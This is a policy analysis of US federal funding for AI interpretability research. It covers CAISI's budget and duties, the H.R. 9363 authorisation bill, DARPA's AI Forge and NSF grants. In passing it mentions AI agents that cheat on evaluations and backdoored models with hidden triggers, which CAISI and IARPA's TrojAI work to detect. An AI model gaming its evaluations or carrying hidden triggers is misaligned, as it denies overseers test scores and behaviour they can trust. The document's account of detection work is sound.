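CAISI has by far the smallest budget of the three bodies behind AI Forge. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it to stress innovation and standards, according to MeriTalk. A month later, the AI Action Plan gave it a part in the DARPA-led programme and the hackathon, but neither task came with funding. CAISI mainly tests what AI models can do rather than explaining why they do it.

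### Duties

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's official page under its newest name, lists six duties:

- develop security guidelines with the rest of NIST and help industry write voluntary standards
- sign voluntary agreements with developers and outside evaluators, and lead unclassified tests for dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons
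- compare American and foreign systems and track international competition
- look for security flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave)
- work with other agencies on methods of evaluation
- represent American interests abroad, especially against foreign regulation

The list does not include interpretability, and neither do the five focus areas that NIST (2026) gave for CAISI in March: domestic adoption of AI, the international market for American AI, competition with China, secure deployment, and protection from adversaries.

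Some of this work could still use interpretability methods. For example, a tester could search a model's internal computations for a backdoor whose trigger does not appear in any test question. CAISI could do this with open-weight Chinese models such as Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which it assessed in 2026, but testing the model's capabilities would not count as mechanistic research.

CAISI's research blog has also covered AI agents that cheat on evaluations. To show that an agent cheated, an evaluator has to work out how it reached its answer, which comes close to the wide definition of interpretability. The purpose of detecting cheating is to get test scores that people can trust.

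CAISI therefore seems to have an advisory role in interpretability research. It can help shape AI Forge's projects and may use some of the methods in its own tests, but its listed duties do not include funding outside research. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory runs a separate AI programme, so interpretability work at NIST does not have to go through CAISI.

### What "up to $10 million" means

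For fiscal 2026, congressional negotiators directed "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI research and measurement work and "up to" $10 million to CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill*. Because the $10 million is a maximum, NIST could have given CAISI $6 million and still followed the instruction, provided it spent the rest of the $55 million on other AI work. Both phrases come from the explanatory statement that accompanied the law, not from the appropriation itself.

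In the first regular budget after the Action Plan, CAISI received $10 million, the same as in each of the two previous fiscal years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The agreement also added work by directing NIST to evaluate American and Chinese AI capabilities, as MeriTalk reported in January 2026.

The centre also has money from an earlier award. MeriTalk reported in July 2024 that the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for technology projects at federal agencies, had awarded it $10 million. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the award as a loan split across two years and puts CAISI's total funding for 2026 at about $15 million. Haley Stevens, a Democratic congresswoman, called it a "one-time grant" in FedScoop's *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute, upgrades to nuclear emergency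 response* and argued that the work needed consistent appropriations.

More money would not necessarily lead to more research quickly. NIST obligated $38.2 million of the $51.0 million in its AI budget line in fiscal 2025, according to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, and planned to catch up by obligating $70.0 million in fiscal 2026. These figures cover all of NIST's AI work, so they do not show whether CAISI was slow to spend.

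### The fiscal 2027 request and the bills

In the fiscal 2027 request, CAISI has the only programme increase at NIST. The president asked for $16.1 million on top of a base of $11 million, for a total of $27 million. The base is slightly above the $10 million for fiscal 2026, perhaps because it includes an adjustment for inflation. In June, *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gave the total as $28 million, but the formal request is the better source.

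About $11 million of the increase would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign models. Another $5 million would pay for researching and publishing evaluations of the most advanced models, with the stated aim of promoting AI that "protects free speech and American values". NIST measures success by the number of testing reports it publishes, which would be eight in fiscal 2027 with the increase and four without it. NIST does not mention interpretability in its justification for the increase.

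The request includes 34 new posts. Five are for AI research scientists, five for AI evaluation scientists and two for specialists in offensive cyber operations. The rest include engineers, data scientists and administrators. An interpretability researcher could fill one of the research posts, but NIST has not reserved any for that field.

University groups would receive very little of the new money directly. Grants account for $829,000 of the increase, or 5%, and research contracts for about $3 million. Even if NIST spent all the extra grant money on interpretability, it could fund fewer than four university researchers for a year, assuming the same salaries and overheads as for AI Forge.

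Congress has not decided how much CAISI will get in fiscal 2027. According to Gates and Szakal, the House committee's bill would give $725.4 million to NIST's laboratory programmes, which include CAISI, compared with $843.9 million in fiscal 2026 and $729.2 million in the president's request. Excluding earmarks, the bill would give NIST more in total than the president requested, but only because it keeps a $175 million programme that helps manufacturers. To give CAISI the full increase under that bill, NIST would have to cut its other laboratory work slightly more than the president proposed.

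Neither the House totals that Gates and Szakal present nor the Senate committee's summary of its draft includes a separate figure for CAISI. Any final figure will probably appear in the text that accompanies the law, as it did for fiscal 2026. Until then, the stopgap keeps NIST funded at roughly last year's rate.

In April 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other organisations urged House appropriators to increase funding for NIST and CAISI (ARI, 2026). They listed interpretability among the work that deserved support but did not propose an amount for it.

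### Permission to spend $20 million

No law establishes CAISI. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, wants the AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, to give the centre a legal basis that could survive a change of president. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032, but the centre's legal basis would expire five years after the bill became law.

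Passing the bill would not by itself increase CAISI's funding. Appropriators could still give the centre $20 million, keep it at $10 million or give it nothing. They have already funded it for three years as part of NIST without an authorisation.

The various sums in circulation have very different standing:

| Amount per year | Where it comes from | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Fiscal 2026 funding | Appropriated to NIST, with "up to" this amount for CAISI |
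| About $15 million | Appropriation plus half of the 2024 award | Estimate of total funding in 2026 |
| $20 million | H.R. 9363 | Proposed authorisation |
| $27 million | President's fiscal 2027 request | Requested |
| $100 million | Obernolte's amendment | Withdrawn |

The president has therefore asked for more than the bill would authorise. If Congress passed the bill without changing the figure, members who wanted to spend less on CAISI could cite $20 million as the level Congress had approved.

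Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" when the committee considered the bill on 25 June. He offered an amendment to raise the amount to $100 million but withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI needed, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The chairman, Brian Babin, also supported a higher figure but did not want it to endanger the bill. Transformer attributes the $20 million figure to House rules, which stop a bill from exceeding a ceiling that the Appropriations Committee sets, currently the same amount.

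Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Obernolte in July that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop reports. He said the government struggles to recruit testing experts because companies pay them far more. In January he wanted CAISI to concentrate on standards, so he may have come to value testing more. He did not ask for interpretability research on either occasion.

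H.R. 9363 would help with recruitment by letting the centre pay up to 15 technical experts more than the usual government rates. Obernolte also offered and withdrew an amendment to remove that limit.

Interpretability appears twice in the bill, both times in connection with standards. The original substitute text lists it among the areas in which the centre would help NIST's laboratories develop voluntary standards and guidelines. Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, then won approval for an amendment that the House Science Committee summarises as adding "explainability and interpretability research". That summary overstates the change, because the committee's *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026) adds only "testing and evaluation to advance" the two subjects, within the same duty to support standards.

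Researchers often disagree about whether an explanation of a model is correct. A standard test for explanations would help agencies compare tools before buying them, but someone would first have to do the research that the test depends on.

The bill would also keep the information companies share with CAISI confidential and prevent governments from using it to regulate those companies. With those protections, developers might give CAISI deeper access to their models, perhaps including the parameters. But CAISI would need a company's consent to publish the information, which would limit what outside researchers could learn.

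The committee approved the bill by 29 votes to 0, after adding to the centre's duties work on standards for AI agents and on AI systems that carry out AI research. It left the funding to be decided later.

The bill had not reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Obernolte said then that Congress could combine it with related bills for a floor vote in December. A December vote would leave very little time, because bills that have not become law lapse when the new Congress begins in January.

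The bill's sponsors could introduce it again, and the change of majority may help. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the $100 million amendment. However, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is still unclear how Democrats will approach AI policy. CAISI also has competition for its role. A bipartisan bill introduced in November would require the National Security Agency to review powerful models before their release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

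### The British institute

The UK's AI Security Institute does similar work with almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer. That would put the institute's budget at just under $90 million a year if Transformer used its own $15 million estimate for CAISI, or just under $60 million if it used the $10 million appropriation. Obernolte's $100 million would give CAISI more than either amount.

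The ratio compares total budgets, so it does not show how much either body spends on interpretability or on grants to outside researchers. For a university group, the grants matter more than the total, because an institute could spend $90 million on its own testers and computing and award nothing to academics.

Transformer also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic, in documents published with recent models, credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. This is weak evidence that the British institute is better at the work, since companies choose which findings to publish and CAISI may have reported some privately. Transformer itself describes CAISI's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington. They include Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended.

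Neither CAISI nor its British counterpart can regulate AI companies. The British institute seems to have more influence inside its government, partly because its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI.

### A disrupted year

In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started, Transformer reports. Chris Fall now leads the centre. In May the Commerce Department took down a web page section about CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models.

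The ban on publication was either partial or temporary, since NIST's page has a notice of CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that came out on 16 June. Even a short ban matters, because outside researchers cannot check or build on unpublished work, and NIST has promised Congress more published reports in return for the extra $16 million.

The centre got its new name in the autumn, after President Trump ordered agencies to call AI "super intelligence". *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) describes the order at NASA. NIST now uses the term "SI systems" in the centre's duties, but its news items still use the old name. The renaming brought no new interpretability task. H.R. 9363 would change the name again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation, which would restore the initials CAISI.

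A reported staff transfer could have a bigger effect. On 12 October, CNA relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, whom the commerce secretary had invited six months earlier to help manage the centre. The report relied on an unnamed White House official, and neither the White House nor the Commerce Department had commented when CNA published it.

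The move could give CAISI more of the influence that Transformer says it lacks, but it would take experienced managers away from a small organisation. Those managers would probably spend more time on the administration's framework for testing advanced models before release, in which CAISI already has a role. An executive order of 2 June calls for developers to be able to give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners, according to MeriTalk. Testers can measure many dangerous capabilities in a month, but a mechanistic study of a new model usually takes longer.

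## How much of the money is new

A sum can look new without adding anything to interpretability research. Three tests help to tell the cases apart:

- **New programme:** an agency has set up something with its own name, managers and calls for proposals.
- **Rising total:** the agency has more to spend than it had the year before.
- **Extra research:** more money goes to interpretability than would have gone to it without the priority.

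The test that matters to the field is whether the money produces extra research, but nobody can observe what the agencies would have done without the AI Action Plan. The other two tests, whether there is a new programme and whether the budget has grown, are easier to check but less reliable. An agency that lets ten interpretability grants expire and spends the same amount on a new interpretability programme has added nothing. An agency with a bigger budget may spend the increase on something else. NSF could add a good deal of extra research with a level budget and no new programme if its reviewers picked more interpretability proposals.

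### AI Forge, CAISI and NSF's AI total

AI Forge is clearly a new programme. DARPA's total budget grew by 9% from fiscal 2025 to fiscal 2026 if one counts the $467 million it received from the separate budget law of July 2025, but it would have fallen by 2% without that money. AI Forge would take up less than 1% of the total, so one can infer little about it from either figure.

AI Forge will probably pay for extra research too, because it invites universities to propose interpretability projects and its research areas match the Plan's. The main doubt is whether DARPA would have funded similar work without the White House priority, as it did with its Explainable AI programme from 2017 to 2021. Another is NSF's contribution, which is unpublished. If it comes out of ordinary computing grants, some of that money would have reached interpretability researchers without AI Forge.

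Even in the best case, the money increases funding for interpretability without increasing the federal budget, because DARPA has to take it from other research, possibly including robotics.

CAISI's $10 million fails all three tests. The centre dates from 2023, it received the same amount in the two previous years, and its listed duties do not include funding interpretability research. The $27 million requested for fiscal 2027 would increase the centre's funding, but NIST as a whole would shrink. According to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), the charter for a July hearing, NIST's AI activities would gain $17 million, while its quantum work would lose $28 million and its biotechnology work $19 million. CAISI's increase would therefore be refocused money, spent mainly on testing.

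NSF's AI total is a label applied to spending, so it fails the first test. NSF also planned to spend the same amount on AI, $655.2 million, in its fiscal 2027 request as in the previous one. According to the committee's charter, this is less than NSF planned for fiscal 2025, a figure missing from the earlier tables. The planned spending was therefore "level" only in comparison with fiscal 2024.

The repeated figure is fairly good evidence that the priority did not lead NSF to request more money for AI research overall. NSF drew up the fiscal 2027 request after the Action Plan was published and after the White House had told agencies to emphasise interpretability in their AI research, so any such increase should have shown up in the total. Interpretability could still have gained a larger share of that total, but NSF does not publish the share.

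### What NSF was already funding

The best-documented federal investment in mechanistic interpretability research began more than a year before the Action Plan. In May 2024, NSF started funding the National Deep Inference Fabric, a project led by Northeastern University that lets researchers examine large open-weight models without owning the hardware to run them.

The project keeps models loaded on shared machines. A researcher writes a short program that lists which activations to record or change, sends it over the internet and gets the results back. Several people can use the same copy of a model at once, which is much cheaper than each university running its own. When NSF announced the grant, it said this kind of access to the most advanced language models was unavailable in academia. The NDIF website now offers researchers free remote access, and the team is building open-source software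 and a national training programme.

NSF announced the grant as $9 million. HigherGov's award record, *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, shows that NSF committed $1.6 million at the start and had raised this to $6.2 million by August 2025. The project was due to run until April 2028, and NSF would have to fund the remaining $2.8 million from later budgets.

NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) is a less clear case. It invited proposals on making machine-learning systems safe, with deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024, and NSF has since archived it. In partnership with the philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, NSF announced $10.9 million for 11 projects. ExecutiveGov describes three of them, all about training systems to behave safely, which need not involve explaining what the systems do.

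Some of this money was not federal. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF, which would pass the money on to researchers through the programme. The grant equals almost half of the $10.9 million, although it may also have supported proposals from the second deadline. Adding the whole programme to a baseline for federal interpretability funding would overstate that baseline, because the programme includes philanthropic money and safety research other than interpretability.

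The National Science Foundation's AI research institutes pose a similar problem on a larger scale. The agency describes their work as "use-inspired". An institute may support a few people who study how models work alongside many who apply AI to farming or education, so its full budget is a poor measure of spending on interpretability.

Individual grants are easier to classify, because each has a short description of the work.

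| Project leader or title | Awarded | Subject | Mechanistic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziyu Yao, George Mason University | $674,100 | The internal mechanisms of language models | Yes |
| Tal Linzen, New York University | $763,741 | Why language models process language differently from people | Mostly behavioural |
| "Logic and the Theory of Neural Language Models" | $760,000 | What language models can and cannot compute | No, mathematical theory |
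| Han Zhao, University of Illinois | $600,000 | Fairness, generalisation and tracing results to training data | No, though one aim in three is interpretability |
| Zhengming Ding, Tulane University | $597,729 | New models whose reasoning people can follow | No, it builds models instead of examining existing ones |

These examples are not a complete list. Yao's project is the most clearly mechanistic, and George Mason University's *NSF CAREER award allows researcher to look under AI’s hood* (2026) reports that it will run for five years. She won the funding through CAREER, an NSF competition for early-career faculty in every field the agency supports. The university announced the award a year after the Action Plan, but the competition is much older than the Plan. A strong proposal like hers could have won without any White House priority.

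The baseline outside NSF is harder to establish. IARPA, the research agency for US intelligence, has funded TrojAI, a programme to detect hidden triggers in AI models. Some of that work involves examining a model's internals, but IARPA does not publish its overall budget. The Department of Energy's most visible AI funding supports the use of AI in science. For example, the budget law of July 2025 gave the department $150 million to prepare scientific data for AI systems, according to the hearing charter.

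### Why keyword counts mislead

No agency appears to publish a total for interpretability research. NSF's budget request gives a total for AI but doesn't divide it by subfield. NIST also reports its AI work as a single sum, and the Pentagon's public list groups research into categories too broad to show a subject this small.

A total built by searching grant descriptions for "interpretability" and similar words would omit the largest award, which funds the National Deep Inference Fabric. NSF's description of the project mentions "inscrutable" systems and experiments on their "internals", but does not use "interpretability" or "interpretable".

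The same search would find the grants at George Mason, Illinois and Tulane, which total $1.87 million. Only a third of that is for mechanistic research. The University of Illinois' *CS professor Han Zhao wins two NSF awards* lists interpretability as one of three weaknesses that Zhao's project addresses, but a simple count would include the full $600,000. Ding's project, NSF's *Toward Interpretable AI*, has "interpretable" in its title, but its goal is to design more transparent systems, so it arguably belongs in a broad count but certainly not in a count of mechanistic research.

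NSF's programme labels do not solve the problem. The agency filed Ding's grant under "Artificial Intelligence" but Linzen's only under "Robust Intelligence", even though he studies how language models work. NSF's *Logic and the Theory of Neural Language Models* presents a different difficulty. The researchers want to know which tasks language models can solve at every scale, and which they can solve at small scales but are certain to fail at larger ones. The answer would help people predict how models behave, which is one of the Action Plan's aims, but it would not explain what any particular model is doing.

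To produce a useful total, people would have to read the grant descriptions and classify the methods. They could publish a broad and a narrow figure, divide the funding of grants with several aims, and count awards separately from obligations. In the White House's fiscal 2028 memo, Kratsios and Vought have already told agencies to develop "gap maps" that compare the grants they make with the unsolved problems in each field. A gap map of NSF's AI research could supply the missing baseline at little cost.

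### An illustrative break-even calculation

Even without a baseline, it is possible to calculate the level of existing spending at which cuts would cancel AI Forge's contribution. AI Forge might add $5 million a year to interpretability if it made ten awards at the first-round cap and gave a third of the money to the subject. Cuts would cancel that gain if existing annual spending equaled $5 million divided by the fraction cut, and would leave the field worse off if existing spending were higher.

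The calculation rests on these assumptions:

- All $5 million is extra and replaces no other interpretability grant.
- Existing interpretability work loses the same percentage as the budget or set of awards used for comparison.
- Both sides use the same definition of interpretability.
- A dollar from AI Forge buys as much research as a dollar from an older grant.

For scale, the last column shows how many more grants of Yao's size, running at the same time, would bring existing spending up to the break-even point. Existing spending here means the National Deep Inference Fabric and Yao's grant, which together average about $2.4 million a year.

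| Cut to existing work | Where the percentage comes from | Break-even point, per year | Further grants needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | Requested cut to NSF's computing directorate, fiscal 2026 | $7.7 million | About 40 |
| 43% | Shortfall in computing awards by July 2026 | $11.6 million | About 70 |
| 17% | Requested cut to the directorate's AI money | $29.4 million | About 200 |
| 7% | Approximate cut to computing, mathematics and physical sciences in NSF's spending plan | $71.4 million | About 510 |
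| 4% | Slightly more than the cut to NSF in the fiscal 2026 law | $125 million | About 910 |

In fiscal 2021 to 2024, NSF's computing directorate made an average of 838 awards by early July each year. If a typical award lasts four years, more than 3,000 are running at any time. Forty interpretability grants would be just over 1% of these, a plausible share for an active field, but more than 900 would be over a quarter, which is implausibly high.

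The request would therefore probably have taken more from interpretability than AI Forge adds. The modest cut that Congress passed almost certainly does not, provided that AI Forge spends its money. The 43% case is the worrying one because it results from NSF's slow grantmaking, not from a budget that Congress rejected. About 70 further grants would be enough for that shortfall to offset the money AI Forge adds, though some of the loss may be temporary if delayed awards come through.

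A cut would also take time to have its full effect. NSF has already committed all of Linzen's grant, which runs until August 2029, so a smaller budget next year would not affect it unless NSF terminated the award. The National Deep Inference Fabric was more exposed in August 2025, when it was still waiting for nearly a third of its money. A 65% cut would mostly hurt people applying for new grants, and the damage would keep growing for several years as old grants expired, although an AI Forge project lasts only one year.

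The assumption that all dollars are equal is probably wrong, but the error could be in either direction. AI Forge offers computing power on top of its awards, while a longer grant is better for training students.

### Is the priority empty?

Critics such as Raj Korpan and Zoe Lofgren have accused the administration of undermining the research that it claims to support. Applied to interpretability, the argument goes roughly like this:

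1. A research priority matters only if it changes what the government spends.
2. The White House has named interpretability several times but has not requested a stated sum for it.
3. It has twice asked Congress to cut NSF by more than half.
4. AI Forge, the one programme that carries out the priority, is small and had announced no awards by late November 2026.
5. The priority is therefore empty.

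The claims about requests and AI Forge are accurate. The opening premise is too strong, because a priority can also protect a grant from termination or help a programme manager defend a project. The conclusion is also too strong, because the programme, though small and late, has a governing council, a research agenda and a closed round of applications. The argument supports the weaker conclusion that the White House made interpretability a priority without giving up anything it wanted more.

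Defenders of the administration can reply that it refocused existing money on AI, that companies already pay for much of the research, or that Congress, not the president, sets the totals. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, gave the most evidence for the first argument in testimony to the House Science Committee on 22 July 2026.

### The $5 billion for AI in science

On the day of the hearing, the White House announced more than $5 billion for the Genesis Mission, its programme for using AI in scientific research. Kratsios told the committee that Washington had to become "opinionated" about its most important priorities, including AI, quantum computing, fusion and space technology, according to IANS's *US pushes AI science race against China*.

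*U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that the money will come from NSF, NASA and other agencies. Kratsios said at the same hearing that overall federal research funding was set to fall in 2027. The $5 billion is therefore mostly a decision about how agencies use money they have or expect to receive, not an addition to the science budget.

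The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) calls the sum "Federal commitments" but does not say how many years it covers or how much each agency will provide. More than 15 agencies are to contribute research awards, funding opportunities, datasets and facilities. Some of these may have existed before the announcement, and a dataset that NASA already owns, for example, could be very useful to a Genesis team without being new money.

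None of the 18 challenges in the announcement is about interpretability. They include finding the causes of chronic disease, planning the electricity grid, designing weapons components and tracing nuclear material. Rozen (2026), reporting for Reuters, also describes the purpose as using AI to tackle long-standing scientific problems. NSF's role in the challenges is mostly to support biology and automated laboratories.

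Some interpretability research could still happen inside these projects. A team that trains a model to predict how proteins behave might examine the model's internals for a principle that biologists missed. The Energy Department chose 278 projects on the day of the announcement, and a few may include such work. Just 0.1% of the $5 billion would match the illustrative $5 million from AI Forge. But the White House has not promised that share, and a scientist who wants to explain a language model has no obvious Genesis challenge to apply to.

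Refocusing has helped some researchers directly. *Trump administration launches $5B AI initiative aimed at advancing science* (Riddle, 2026) reports that in January an agency told Farren Isaacs, a synthetic biologist at Yale, that it was ending the programme whose grant he wanted to renew. He then won Genesis funding because his laboratory was already developing AI to design genomes.

Isaacs lost one grant and then gained another, a good example of money moving from one label to another. His case also shows that Genesis benefits scientists who can use AI as a tool in their own field. Interpretability researchers study AI itself, yet the refocusing may leave them no better off.

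NSF's recent spending on infrastructure follows the same pattern. It announced $83 million for integrated data systems, including several that support AI-driven science. That is more than nine times its award for the National Deep Inference Fabric. In September the agency also launched a centre to widen access to computing power and other resources for AI research, according to *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (Kelley, 2026). Interpretability researchers could benefit from that centre, since they also need computing power.

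### Companies and Congress

The argument that companies already pay for this research has some merit. The leading AI companies employ interpretability teams and can study models that academics cannot inspect. Kratsios and Vought want federal research money to attract private investment rather than replace it, and AI Forge fits this approach because companies are expected to provide computing power and model credits.

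Private spending is a reason for the government to choose its projects carefully, but it does not show that the priority brought federal money to the field. If company research were enough, the White House would have had little reason to recommend a federal programme. The Federation of American Scientists also quotes industry researchers who say that the field still needs "significant investment" in basic science. And much of the companies' research depends on private access to their own models, so outsiders cannot repeat it.

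The government could also have supported company research through tax credits, which the federation proposed for businesses that invest in interpretability or adopt interpretable systems. The credits would reduce tax revenue rather than draw on an agency's budget, so they would not appear in a count of appropriations or grants. The White House did not include them in the Action Plan's recommendations on interpretability.

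Only Congress can appropriate money, so it would be unfair to blame the White House for every limit on NSF's budget. But Congress gave NSF about $4.8 billion more for fiscal 2026 than the president had requested, so a lack of appropriations does not explain why NSF announced no interpretability programme of its own.

The executive branch also controls how agencies use their total funding. At the July hearing, lawmakers asked Kratsios about nearly $1 billion in held-up NSF grants. He said he was not aware of the details and that NSF needed to be "more deliberative" about what it funds, Kovac writes. He also denied that the White House was involved in individual NSF grant decisions, according to IANS. That is hard to reconcile with the May 2025 message about a White House list of grants to terminate, though the practice may have stopped by the time Kratsios testified.

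### Students and general grants

Critics also argue that interpretability research depends on students and general grants that lack the protection of an AI label. Yao's award is the best evidence. It funds exactly the kind of research the Action Plan calls for, but she won it through a general competition that NSF planned to end in its fiscal 2026 request. If Congress had accepted that request, NSF could have kept its total AI funding level while ending the competition that funded her.

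The National Deep Inference Fabric also depends on general funding for the computers it runs on, which are at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois and serve researchers in many other fields. NCSA's *NSF Awards Additional $9.8 Million for Delta, DeltaAI* reports a separate NSF award for those systems that is larger than the Fabric's own grant. Without the shared computers, the Fabric would have had to buy its own or host much smaller models.

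Either project may still count toward NSF's AI total. NSF adds up that total across the whole agency, and it may well include a CAREER award for research on language models or part of the cost of an AI supercomputer. Linzen's grant may count too, despite its label. The evidence shows that interpretability researchers rely on general competitions and shared facilities. If those shrink, protecting the AI total will help them only if NSF opens another way to apply.

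NSF expected to fund 7% of competitive proposals under its fiscal 2027 request, down from 18%, according to the House Science Committee. AI proposals would presumably do better than average, but a new professor choosing a research topic would still have a much lower chance of winning a first grant.

The evidence on students is more mixed. At the hearing, Lofgren blamed the administration for reductions in graduate admissions, and uncertainty about grants gives universities a good reason to admit fewer students. But NSF awarded a record number of graduate fellowships in 2026. Neither trend is specific to interpretability.

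A better test would be to collect recent interpretability papers by university groups and look up each federal grant in their acknowledgements. If most of the grants came from AI programmes, the critics would be overstating the danger. If most came from general competitions, fellowships and shared computing, NSF's overall success rate for applications would be a better guide to the field's future than its total AI funding.
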